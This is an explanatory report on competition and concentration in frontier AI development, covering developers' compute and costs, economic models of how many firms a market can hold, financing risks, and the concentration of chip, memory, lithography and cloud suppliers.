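# The Market Structure of Frontier AI Development: Competition, Concentration and the Supply of Chips

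## Frontier AI developers, their suppliers and the measures of concentration

Frontier AI developers, or labs, are the companies that build AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. A model is a program whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called parameters, which the developer sets by training it on large amounts of text, images and other data. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all run on such models.

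Few companies develop frontier AI. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), in which the research organisation Epoch AI estimates who uses the world's AI chips, covers five: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX). All five are American or have American parents. Epoch AI (2026) believes that they had more computing capacity than any other developers in 2025 and 2026, though their models were not necessarily the five best. They release new models often. In July 2026 OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI all released models within a week, according to Euronews' *OpenAI, Meta and xAI unleash flurry of new AI models this week* (2026), and in November the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

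China's leading developers include DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai. Epoch AI has not yet estimated their computing capacity, largely because its staff know the American industry better. Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) described open-weight models like DeepSeek's as not too far behind in quality.

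### The supply chain

Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, designs them in specialised software and leaves the manufacturing to others. Google and Amazon also design AI chips, the TPU and the Trainium respectively, mainly for their own data centres. The finished designs go to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. For the most advanced chips, the foundry is usually TSMC in Taiwan.

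The foundry uses light to print circuits onto silicon discs, layer by layer. The finest layers require extreme-ultraviolet scanners, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. A step like this, with one or very few suppliers and no ready substitute, is called a chokepoint.

A fast processor is of little use if data reaches it slowly, so each AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all of it. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into a single unit, called an accelerator, and TSMC also does most of this packaging. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traced the supply chain further back, to electricity and refined minerals such as gallium, and found that control generally becomes more concentrated from the finished model back to the raw materials.

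Data centres house tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators and supply them with power, cooling and fast connections. Most of the largest belong to the hyperscalers: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. Even well-funded companies cannot build these data centres quickly. Akimitsu notes that a typical new power plant in the United States now waits about five years to connect to the grid.

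Developers train their models in these buildings and run them there for customers. A customer may use the developer's own app, connect its software to the model through a programming interface, or buy access from a cloud company that hosts the model. When a cloud company hosts the model, its contract with the developer determines what each earns. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes two such arrangements. Anthropic pays for the computing, records all the revenue as its own and gives the cloud company a share. Under the terms it renegotiated with Microsoft in April 2026, OpenAI gets no share of what Microsoft earns by hosting OpenAI's models.

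### Using compute, owning it and renting it

Compute is the computing capacity available to a developer, in chips and the power to run them. Chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI converts them all into H100-equivalents (H100e). It takes the peak number of 8-bit operations per second that a chip can perform, divides by the figure for Nvidia's H100, and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. These are theoretical peak speeds, and real workloads fall short of them by varying amounts.

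Developers use compute for research, training and inference. Research includes running experiments at various scales, generating synthetic training data, and developing models that are never released. Training, in the narrow sense, is the final run that produces a named model. Inference is running a finished model to answer customers' requests. Epoch AI estimates that roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference and half to research and training combined.

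Final training runs account for only a small part of that research-and-training half. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024, of which only about a tenth paid for the final runs of released models. They made the same calculation for MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. The final runs came to about 23 per cent of MiniMax's $141 million and 12 per cent of Z.ai's $216 million. If most of the money goes on finding out what works, a follower that can learn from the leader might avoid much of that spending. Such a follower should spend relatively more on final runs, and MiniMax fits that pattern but Z.ai does not. Three companies are too few to settle the question, and the estimates have wide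 error margins.

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, and since 2026 also from CoreWeave and SpaceX. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs belong to companies that own huge numbers of chips, but they share those chips with other parts of the business. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and Meta uses many of its chips to select the posts and advertisements that people see on Instagram. Counting chips by owner therefore gives a different picture of the industry than counting them by user.

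Renting compute spares a developer the cost of building its own capacity but exposes it to other financial risks. Anthropic's S-1, the prospectus an American company must file before selling shares to the public, appeared in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, pointed out that the company must pay its cloud suppliers whatever happens, while its customers can leave at any time, so a slowdown in demand would sharply reduce its margins.

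A developer's compute supplier may also be its competitor. SpaceX disclosed in its S-1, in a passage highlighted by Willison (2026), that Anthropic has agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at the Colossus data centres, one of which SpaceX was using at the time to train its next model, Grok 5. Either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic relies on a competitor for part of its compute and could lose it within three months, though SpaceX would give up $15 billion a year by ending the deal.

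### Kinds of market

An oligopoly is a market with so few sellers that each must consider how the others will respond. Three petrol stations on the same stretch of road are an oligopoly because an owner who cuts the price knows that the other two will see the new price and may match it. A wheat farmer does not need to consider this, because other farmers will not notice what one farm charges.

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve at a lower total cost than two or more could. Water supply is the usual example. Suppose a town's pipes cost $1 million a year to maintain and serving each of its 10,000 households adds $20. One company can supply the town for $1.2 million a year, while two companies, each with pipes under every street, would need $2.2 million. The difference arises because each company must pay a large cost that does not grow with its number of customers, and training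 an AI model is a cost of this kind.

A market with few sellers does not always have high prices. The economist William Baumol argued in 1982 that even a lone seller will keep its prices close to cost in a contestable market, one in which the threat of entry restrains the firms already there. For example, the only airline on a route would be unwise to charge much above cost if any rival with a spare plane could start flying the route within a month, and move the plane elsewhere if the venture failed. The argument assumes that entrants have the same technology as the incumbent and face no sunk costs, meaning money that a firm cannot get back when it leaves. No real market fully meets those conditions, and AI meets them only in part. Some of the money spent on chips can be recovered, since SpaceX could rent its data centres to Anthropic, but the money spent on a training run that produces a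 poor model cannot.

A company is vertically integrated when it owns several successive steps of a supply chain. Google, for example, designs chips, owns data centres, trains models and sells products that run on them. It is also one of Anthropic's main suppliers. An integrated firm can cut costs by supplying itself, but it may also have an incentive to treat outside customers worse than its own divisions.

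### The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index

Competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares of all the firms, in per cent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If a town's three bakeries have 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the bread trade, the index is 50² + 30² + 20² = 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the biggest bakery has half the trade but accounts for about two-thirds of the total. The index ranges from near 0, when there are many tiny firms, to 10,000, when a single firm has the whole market.

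The index is easier to picture when converted into the number of equal-sized firms that would produce it, which is 10,000 divided by the index. The town's three bakeries are as concentrated as a market with about 2.6 equal-sized firms (10,000 ÷ 3,800). If the two smaller bakeries merged, the index would rise by twice the product of their shares (2 × 30 × 20 = 1,200) to 5,000, the same as for two equal-sized firms.

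US agencies generally consider a market moderately concentrated if its index score is between 1,000 and 1,800 and highly concentrated if it is above 1,800, according to the Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*. A market of six equal firms scores 1,667, just under the upper threshold, and a market of five scores 2,000. The Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the 2023 Merger Guidelines, calls a rise of more than 100 points significant. The upper threshold is a policy choice and was 2,500 under the 2010 guidelines. The second Trump administration kept the 2023 version, The Global Legal Post reports.

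A high index does not prove market power, the ability to hold prices above the competitive level or otherwise ignore rivals. Akimitsu, whose work relies on the index, collects other economists' warnings about this. A firm may have a large share because it is better or cheaper, in which case the index rises while customers benefit. The index also leaves out firms that could soon enter the market. The result depends heavily on how the analyst defines the market and what they count. In Akimitsu's own figures for AI models, the field looks fragmented when shares are measured by company and highly concentrated when they are measured by country. Shares of revenue, compute and usage may also differ.

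### A race between two developers

Market shares also leave out danger, and for AI safety the danger is what matters most. A small invented example shows how competition can bear on it. Two developers, A and B, share a market worth 10, in any unit of money. If they move at the same speed, each gets 5. If only one hurries, it reaches customers sooner and takes 8, and the careful one keeps 2. Each developer that hurries also adds some chance of a serious accident. Let the expected damage (the probability times the harm) be 10 for each one that hurries, of which 2 falls on that developer, 2 on its rival and 6 on the public. After those losses, the results are:

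| | B takes care | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | A 5, B 5, public 0 | A 0, B 6, public −6 |
| **A hurries** | A 6, B 0, public −6 | A 1, B 1, public −12 |

Whatever B does, A gains 3 in sales by hurrying and loses 2 in expected damage, so A hurries. B hurries for the same reason. Each ends up with 1, although each would get 5 if both slowed down. Neither can do better alone, because a developer that slowed down by itself would drop from 1 to 0. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own. A standing concert audience is also in one, because anyone who sat down alone would see nothing, even though everyone would see just as well if all sat.

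The problem comes from an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person making the decision. When A hurries, it causes 10 in damage, but it leaves 8 of that out of its decision because the 8, called the hazard externality, falls on others. If A had to bear more than 3 of the 10 itself, for instance through legal liability, it would take care whatever B did.

This result depends on the payoffs in the table. If buyers distrust a rushed product, so that a developer hurrying alone ends with 4 instead of 6, there are two equilibria. Both developers take care or both hurry, and in either case neither gains by changing course alone. Each will then take care if it has good reason to believe the other will. In the original table, that belief is not enough, because a developer does best by hurrying while its rival takes care. The example also assumes that speed only moves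 customers from one company to the other. If faster progress brought cures or cheaper goods sooner, the public's column would need to include that benefit as well as the risk.

People who study this industry disagree about whether the field is narrowing to a few developers and whether narrowing would make AI safer. Rising training costs and dependence on a handful of chip suppliers and data-centre owners suggest that the field is narrowing, but competitors close behind the leaders, open-weight models and customers who can easily switch suggest that it may not be. If there were fewer developers, each might bear more of the danger it creates, and they might find it easier to agree on a slower pace. They would also hold more power over everyone else, with fewer rivals to check them or to offer an alternative when one of them goes wrong.

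## The case that rising fixed costs leave room for only a few developers

Training a frontier model costs a great deal, while using it to answer one more question costs very little. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024, published in *Economic Policy* in 2025), Korinek and Vipra argue that this cost structure could eventually leave the field to a few developers, or even to one. They accept that developers were competing fiercely at the time of writing, but they worry about what will happen as frontier models become more expensive to train.

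### Fixed costs and scarce inputs

A developer's largest fixed cost is pre-training, the stage at which a model learns general skills from huge amounts of data. Fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular use, adds a smaller fixed cost. Only the cost of inference grows with the number of requests. Suppose training costs $1 billion and each customer costs $10 a year to serve. A developer with 10 million customers needs $110 from each of them to break even in a year, and one with 100 million customers needs only $20.

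The same model can check computer code, plan a holiday and edit a letter. Korinek and Vipra therefore expect large economies of scope, meaning savings from making several products together. A company that trained its own model just for travel agents would bear much of the same cost but spread it over far fewer customers.

The main inputs also favour companies that are already large. Scaling laws, which predict how much a model will improve with more training compute, make it less risky for a developer to spend more. According to Korinek and Vipra, the compute used to train frontier models grew about fourfold a year over 15 years, and spending on it grew about threefold a year. Training data has become harder to get, partly because many websites now block the crawlers that collect it. By 2024, 79 per cent of American news sites were blocking OpenAI's crawlers. Google and Meta can train on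 material from their own platforms, such as YouTube and Instagram. A developer without a platform can generate synthetic data, but this takes compute, which is also scarce.

Few people know how to build frontier models, and the skill takes years to acquire. These people tend to prefer employers with plenty of compute and strong colleagues, so a newcomer must pay extra to attract them. An earlier study by Epoch AI found that research staff accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of the cost of developing a frontier model, hardware for 47 to 67 per cent, and energy for the small remainder.

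Before ChatGPT appeared, Narechania (2022), in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly*, had argued that systems based on machine learning could be natural monopolies. Economists call the exact condition subadditivity. With C for cost and Q₁ and Q₂ for the outputs of two firms, it is:

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

Suppose training a model costs F and each answer costs c. Two developers supplying Q₁ and Q₂ answers spend 2F + c(Q₁ + Q₂) in total, while a single developer supplying all of them spends F + c(Q₁ + Q₂), which is always F less. Narechania compared machine learning with railways, electric grids and telephone networks, whose prices and service governments came to regulate. He suggested that similar regulation could limit intrusive data collection and discrimination by algorithms. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) later extended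 the analysis to the whole AI supply chain.

Narechania also conceded that the fixed costs of software were "in absolute terms, not all that high" compared with those of a power plant and a grid, so duplicating them wasted little. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) quotes this concession in its case against the theory. Frontier models now cost far more to develop than ordinary software, which weakens the concession. But even if having a single firm would save a lot of money, the number of firms depends on what each can earn.

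### How many developers a market can hold

Economists often work this out with a model that Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838. Several firms sell an identical product. Each decides how much to sell, taking the others' quantities as given, and the price settles where buyers take the whole amount. The lecture notes *Static Models of Oligopoly* use a simple version with the price p = 1 − X/S, where X is the total quantity sold and S is the size of the market. Firms pay a fixed cost to enter and nothing to serve each customer.

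A firm that sells one more unit gains the price of that unit, 1 − X/S. It also pushes the price down slightly on the x units it already sells, which costs it x/S. The firm expands until the gain and the loss are equal:

1 − X/S = x/S

If there are N identical firms, X equals Nx, and solving the equation gives x = S/(N + 1). Putting this back into the price formula gives a price of 1/(N + 1). Each firm's earnings are the quantity times the price:

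S/(N + 1)²

New firms enter as long as these earnings cover the fixed cost F. Entry therefore stops near the point where S/(N + 1)² = F, which means:

N = √(S/F) − 1

The result needs rounding down when it is not a whole number. Three cases show how it behaves.

| Market size S | Fixed cost F | S/F | Number of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 25 | 36 | 5 |
| 900 | 100 | 9 | 2 |
| 3,600 | 100 | 36 | 5 |

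In the smaller market with the lower fixed cost, five firms earn 25 each and just cover it. A sixth would cut everyone's earnings to about 18, so it stays out. If the fixed cost rises to 100, the market can hold only two firms, but if the market also grows fourfold, there is room for five again. The number of firms depends on the ratio of market size to fixed cost, so a rising training bill does not reduce the number of developers if the market grows in proportion. Korinek and Vipra think rising costs increasingly push AI towards natural monopoly, but they also expect the market to grow and consider it unclear which will grow faster.

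The number of firms also rises more slowly than the ratio, because each entrant takes customers from the others and lowers the price for everyone. The ratio must quadruple for the number of firms to go from five to eleven.

A market can be a natural monopoly in Narechania's sense and still support several firms. In the example with S = 900 and F = 25, a single firm could supply the whole market and save the 100 that the other four spend on fixed costs. Yet five firms can survive, because competition leaves the price high enough to cover the duplicated costs. The product's value to buyers, minus the fixed costs, is 350 with two firms but only 312.5 with five. *Static Models of Oligopoly* derives the general result that free entry in this kind of market brings in more firms than would be best. The calculation leaves out innovation, safety and the political power of large companies, which may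 matter much more in AI.

### When spending buys quality

The entry formula treats the fixed cost F as given, like the price of the smallest workable factory. Sutton, in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), studied markets in which firms choose part of that cost themselves, for example by deciding how much to spend on advertising or research. Economists call these endogenous sunk costs. Firms spend more in a larger market because winning customers is worth more there. Where these costs are important, F rises with market size S, and growth need not make room for new firms.

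Polo (2016), in *Entry Games and Free Entry Equilibria*, explains this with a small model that the economist Richard Schmalensee devised for advertising. It works equally well for spending on quality. Prices are fixed, and the firms compete for a pot of money M, which is what all the customers together pay above the cost of serving them. A firm that spends Aᵢ wins this share of the customers:

Aᵢ^γ / (A₁^γ + A₂^γ + … + A_N^γ)

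The number γ measures how strongly customers respond to spending. When γ is 1, a firm that spends twice as much as its only rival wins two-thirds of the customers. When γ is 1.5, it wins about three-quarters.

Each firm keeps raising its spending until an extra dollar brings in only a dollar. If all N firms are alike, each ends up spending γM(N − 1)/N², and each receives M/N. Comparing the two shows that firms can cover this spending only if:

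γ(N − 1)/N ≤ 1

M has dropped out, so the size of the market doesn't matter. If γ is above 1, the number of firms can never exceed γ/(γ − 1), which is three when γ is 1.5. Suppose M is 900. Three firms would each receive 300 and spend 300. With a fourth firm, each would receive 225 and spend about 253, so all four would lose money. If the market grew a hundredfold, receipts and spending would too, and there would still be room for only three firms. If customers respond weakly, with γ at 1 or less, a growing market does attract more firms, as in the Cournot model.

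Robinson and Chiang (1996), in *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?*, tested the theory on data from real industries and found support for most of its predictions. Minimum concentration was higher in markets with endogenous sunk costs, and it fell more slowly as those markets grew.

Frontier training fits much of Sutton's description. Developers choose how much to spend on their next model, scaling laws let them buy quality fairly predictably, and they have spent more as the market has grown. The value of γ is more doubtful. Doubling compute usually makes a model only somewhat better, and many customers are content with a cheaper model a little behind the best. Rivals can also learn from the leader's work and so avoid much of its research spending. Sutton's limit is therefore most plausible for the hardest and most valuable tasks, where a small gain in quality can win the customer. For routine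 work, spending on quality wins fewer customers, which leaves room for many more developers, including those that release open-weight models.

### What frontier development costs in 2026

The most expensive single training run now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg follows Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026 and finds that this cost has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, after adjusting for inflation. It has about doubled every year, which makes Epoch AI's older forecast of runs above $1 billion by 2027 look reasonable. At that pace, a run that cost $500 million in 2026 would cost about $8 billion in 2030. Korinek and Vipra mentioned a much steeper path, with simple extrapolation leading to trillion-dollar models by the end of the decade.

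Goldstein and Salib argue that such sums are small relative to the market. They cite speculation that GPT-5 cost about $1 billion to train, estimate that serving ChatGPT's users costs perhaps $5 billion a year, and note that OpenAI expected more than $13 billion of revenue in 2025. On these figures, OpenAI would have about $8 billion left after serving customers, eight times the cost of the training run. In the entry formula, F would be low compared with S.

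But the comparison counts only the final training run and leaves out most of the cost of staying at the frontier. Epoch AI estimated that all of OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024 cost roughly $5 billion. If that is the fixed cost, the $8 billion covers it less than twice, even before salaries. Goldstein and Salib themselves attribute the developers' losses mainly to heavy investment in research and growth. This spending is an endogenous sunk cost, because a developer that cut it could become profitable for a while but would probably fall behind.

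Total spending on compute is also rising faster than the cost of the largest run. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. These totals include the cost of serving customers, which rises with sales, so they overstate the growth in fixed costs.

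The market has grown quickly too. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $3 billion for the whole generative AI market in 2023. By March 2026, OpenAI alone was earning revenue at a rate of more than $25 billion a year, according to a report cited by Goldstein and Salib. Revenue has therefore at least roughly kept up with the cost of the largest training run. So far, these figures show little sign of the squeeze that Korinek and Vipra feared, although a full account of research spending might reveal it.

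### Price competition and market tipping

The most obvious objection is that AI developers compete hard with one another. OpenAI launched its o3 model at $10 per million tokens of input (a token is a word or part of one) and in August 2025 charged $1.25 for GPT-5, which was more capable. Goldstein and Salib treat price cuts like this as direct evidence of a competitive market. Leads have also been short. The first draft of Korinek and Vipra's article, in September 2023, described GPT-4 as well ahead of every other model. When they revised it in November 2024, 16 developers had models that ranked above the original GPT-4.

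In a market with high fixed costs, though, fierce price competition can lead to fewer firms. Korinek and Vipra thought that competition between the leading developers was close to Bertrand competition, in which firms with identical products undercut one another until the price covers only the cost of serving a customer, leaving nothing to pay for training. In the earlier market with S = 900 and F = 25, five firms survive under Cournot competition. If firms colluded and charged the monopoly price, they would have 225 to share, enough to cover the fixed costs of nine firms. Under Bertrand competition, a second firm could never recover its fixed cost, so only one would remain.

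A price war among several developers can therefore last only while somebody pays for the losses. Korinek and Vipra compare the situation with the early years of online platforms, when many companies accepted losses in the hope of dominating later. Most of them disappeared when the losses became unsustainable, and the few survivors could charge more, an outcome economists call market tipping.

A few firms came to dominate platform markets partly because of network effects, which make a service more valuable to each user as others join. Korinek and Vipra consider these effects much weaker in AI, since one person gains little when another starts using ChatGPT. More users supply more data for improving a model, but this data is not the main source of better quality. Goldstein and Salib add that developers now improve models largely by training them on tasks in virtual environments, which makes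 user data even less important. Habit is a stronger force than network effects, because many people stay with the assistant they already know. Economies of scale in AI are as large as they were for platforms.

The AI market could also tip toward one developer in a way that platform markets could not. A developer with a better model can use it to do research and write code, which helps it build the next model sooner. As long as progress does not become harder too quickly, the leader would pull further ahead with each generation. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop, and in the extreme case it would produce a monopoly that rivals could not catch. Unlike the entry formula, this argument applies whatever the size of the market, but it assumes that the leader keeps its best model, and what it learns from it, away from rivals.

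A developer that cannot cover its costs alone may join a larger company. Korinek and Vipra see strong reasons for developers to integrate with companies that own compute and data, and with sellers of products such as office software. Integration can lower prices, because the customer no longer pays a separate profit margin at each step. It can also allow the combined company to deny rivals an input or a route to customers. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI, including its founders, and paid $650 million for a licence to its technology. Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra believe that rising investment requirements contributed to these deals.

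Korinek and Vipra's main example of successful entry now also suggests that the market has room for only a few developers. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months its Grok-2 model ranked among the best three. Korinek and Vipra took this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could enter, but xAI has since become part of SpaceX and is no longer a separate company.

### Finance and the effects of a bust

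The money for all this comes partly from profits that technology companies make elsewhere. West (2026) testified to the US Senate's banking committee in June that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had spent about $131 billion on data centres in the first quarter of 2026, 71 per cent more than a year earlier. They expected to spend about $700 billion over the whole year. Analysts at Morgan Stanley projected that big technology companies would spend nearly $3 trillion through 2028 and generate only half of that in cash, so they would have to raise the rest. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, warns that some of them borrow through separate legal entities, which keeps the debt off their own balance sheets and makes their financial health harder to judge.

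OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to draw on, so they depend on investors. In February 2026 OpenAI announced a $110 billion funding round from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, and Anthropic raised $30 billion. Fortune (2026) described an expectation that such companies could always raise more by selling shares to the public or from Middle Eastern sovereign wealth funds. Many investors thought this easy access to capital would spare AI the booms and busts that American railways went through three times between 1869 and 1896. Their confidence had begun to weaken by mid-2026.

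Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a bust like those of the railways could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. The railways are a fair precedent, because their track remained when its owners failed and whoever still had money could buy it. According to Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, the industry consolidated after the Panic of 1873, and by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the country's track.

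The entry formula supports the same conclusion. If the market shrank from 3,600 to 900 while the fixed cost stayed at 100, there would be room for two firms instead of five. Failing developers could sell their data centres and trained models, which would still be useful. Google and Meta could rely on advertising income until demand recovered, but an independent developer with large compute bills would have much less time.

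However, a bust would not necessarily favour the largest companies. Those that had borrowed heavily to build data centres might be unable to buy anything. Fixed costs could also fall, since chips and computing time would become cheaper and developers might abandon the spending race that had raised their costs. Princeton CITP also suggests that research on open-weight models could survive a bust and support later innovation. A new company could build on a bankrupt developer's model without buying the developer.

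## The case that market power lies with chip suppliers and cloud owners

Akimitsu argues that concern about an AI oligopoly should focus on the chip supply chain rather than on model developers. About a dozen firms share the market for frontier models, but several inputs to AI chips each come from three or fewer suppliers. A developer that cannot get these inputs, or must pay whatever the seller asks, gains little from having many competitors in its own market.

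### Concentration along the supply chain

Akimitsu calculated the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index for each step of the supply chain, using the latest data available in July 2026. The market shares came from trade analysts for cloud services, memory and packaging, and from the US Geological Survey for gallium. Where a source grouped small suppliers together, Akimitsu included them in the market total but added nothing to the index for them, so the results are minimums. For example, TSMC has about 90 per cent of advanced packaging, which gives an index of 90² = 8,100. If a single rival had the other 10 per cent, the index would be 8,200.

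| Step | Largest share | Index | Equal-sized suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (largest provider) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud services | 63% (top three together) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (top three together) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (largest maker) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 |
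| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1.0 |

Concentration is measured by country for gallium and by company for the other steps. Only models and cloud services score below 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the level above which US agencies consider a market highly concentrated.

The figure for models is the weakest. It comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers reach many companies' models through one account. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic in July 2026, which is unlikely to be true of AI use as a whole. The data leave out people who use the ChatGPT app and companies that buy directly from Anthropic. OpenRouter's users also tend to like switching between models. If one developer had 60 per cent of all use, its share alone would add 3,600 to the index. Akimitsu labels the figure a proxy and also gives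 a developer-level index of about 490, but that index is based on how many frontier models each organisation released, not how much they were used.

The cloud figure has a similar problem. It may not match the hyperscalers' share of AI compute, because cloud revenue includes data storage and ordinary web hosting.

The hardware figures are more robust, even though some rest on a single analyst's estimate. If TSMC's true share of packaging were 80 per cent, the index would still be at least 6,400. Akimitsu's evidence that the hardware steps are highly concentrated is therefore strong, but the evidence against high concentration in the market for models is much weaker.

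### Lithography, fabrication and memory

ASML's extreme-ultraviolet scanners print circuits using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, more than 30 times shorter than that of blue light. A laser produces this light by striking about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second. Air and glass absorb the light, so the scanner works in a vacuum and steers the beam with extremely smooth mirrors made by the German company Zeiss. ASML needed about two decades to turn the idea into a machine fit for mass production, and in 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC bought shares in the company and helped pay for the work. Nikon and Canon, its rivals in older kinds of lithography, never brought such a machine to market. A newcomer would have to design the scanner, find a supplier of comparable mirrors, and persuade a foundry to risk production on an unproven machine.

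A shortage of scanners affects developers slowly, because a foundry can keep making chips with the scanners it has, but it needs more scanners to add production lines. ASML's output therefore limits the growth of chip supply over several years more than it limits what TSMC can ship this month.

Samsung and Intel also own ASML scanners, yet Akimitsu puts 92 per cent of leading-edge logic fabrication in Taiwan, where TSMC does most of its manufacturing. Owning the machines is not enough because a chip goes through hundreds of steps, and a small error in any of them can ruin it. Foundries learn to avoid these errors by making huge numbers of chips, which a newcomer without customers cannot do. Even TSMC takes years to add capacity in a new place. It announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024.

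In advanced packaging, a thin slice of silicon carries thousands of tiny connections between the processor and its memory. One bad connection can waste an expensive processor and all the memory beside it, so customers hesitate to try a new supplier. TSMC's packaging capacity was still scarce in November 2026, when Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* reported that Nvidia's rivals could not get enough of it.

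To make high-bandwidth memory, manufacturers thin ordinary memory chips, stack them and connect them with vertical wires. Akimitsu's concentration index of 4,174 is consistent with market shares of about 57, 22 and 21 per cent for the three makers. New designs must pass each chip company's tests, and Samsung, one of the world's largest memory makers, spent more than a year getting one generation through Nvidia's tests.

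Memory appears to have been the input in shortest supply in late 2026. On an August call with investors, transcribed in FactSet's *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Nvidia's finance chief Colette Kress described "extreme pricing conditions" and expected prices to rise further in 2027. Memory makers can build more factories, but these take years to open. After repeated gluts in the industry, managers have reason to fear that a factory ordered in a boom will open in a slump.

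### Nvidia and CUDA

Akimitsu cites an estimate that Nvidia supplies about 86 per cent of AI accelerators. That share alone would give a concentration index of 7,396. Nvidia's main product is a rack of 72 processors, linked so closely that they work almost as one machine. It also sells the networking that joins many racks together.

Nvidia's CUDA software, which dates from 2007, is as hard to replace as its hardware. CUDA lets programmers use Nvidia's chips for general-purpose computing and includes thousands of ready-made routines for common tasks. A company that moves to another chip must replace those routines, retune its programs and check that they still give the right results. Every program written for CUDA makes Nvidia's chips more useful to the next buyer, so network effects are much stronger for these chips than for AI models.

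The largest developers have the resources to switch away from Nvidia's chips, and Anthropic already uses Google's and Amazon's as well. A hospital or a small cloud company usually cannot spare the engineers to switch. Such customers are important to Nvidia, whose chief financial officer, Colette Kress, expected buyers other than the hyperscalers to provide roughly half of its data-centre sales.

In the three months to 25 October 2026, Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion, 103 per cent more than a year earlier. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the products, was 74.8 per cent, and its net income was $65.3 billion. Data centres brought in about 93 per cent of the revenue, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). The company forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the following quarter. Nvidia has also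 agreed to buy Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing open-weight models, as secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) notes.

### Prices and scarce chips

A supplier with no close rival can take much of the profit that developers would otherwise earn. Suppose a chip costs $20 to make and can serve one customer for a year, and developers have no other costs. At a price of P dollars, (100 − P) million customers will buy. If one company made the chips and served the customers, it would charge $60, serve 40 million people and make a profit of $1.6 billion.

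Now suppose that one company makes the chips and sells them at a price w to a single developer. The developer earns (P − w)(100 − P), which is highest when:

P = (100 + w)/2

The number of customers is then (100 − w)/2, so the chip supplier earns:

(w − 20)(100 − w)/2

The supplier does best when w is $60. If many developers compete instead, they push the price to customers down to w, and the supplier again does best by charging $60.

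| | Chip price | Price to customers | Customers (millions) | Supplier's profit ($m) | Developers' profit ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier, one developer | $60 | $80 | 20 | 800 | 400 |
| One supplier, many developers | $60 | $60 | 40 | 1,600 | 0 |

With a single developer, the chip supplier and the developer each add a profit margin, and customers pay $80. Economists call this double marginalisation, and Akimitsu traces the idea to a 1950 article by Joseph Spengler. Competition between developers lowers the price only to $60, which is what a single company that controlled everything would charge, and all the profit goes to the chip supplier.

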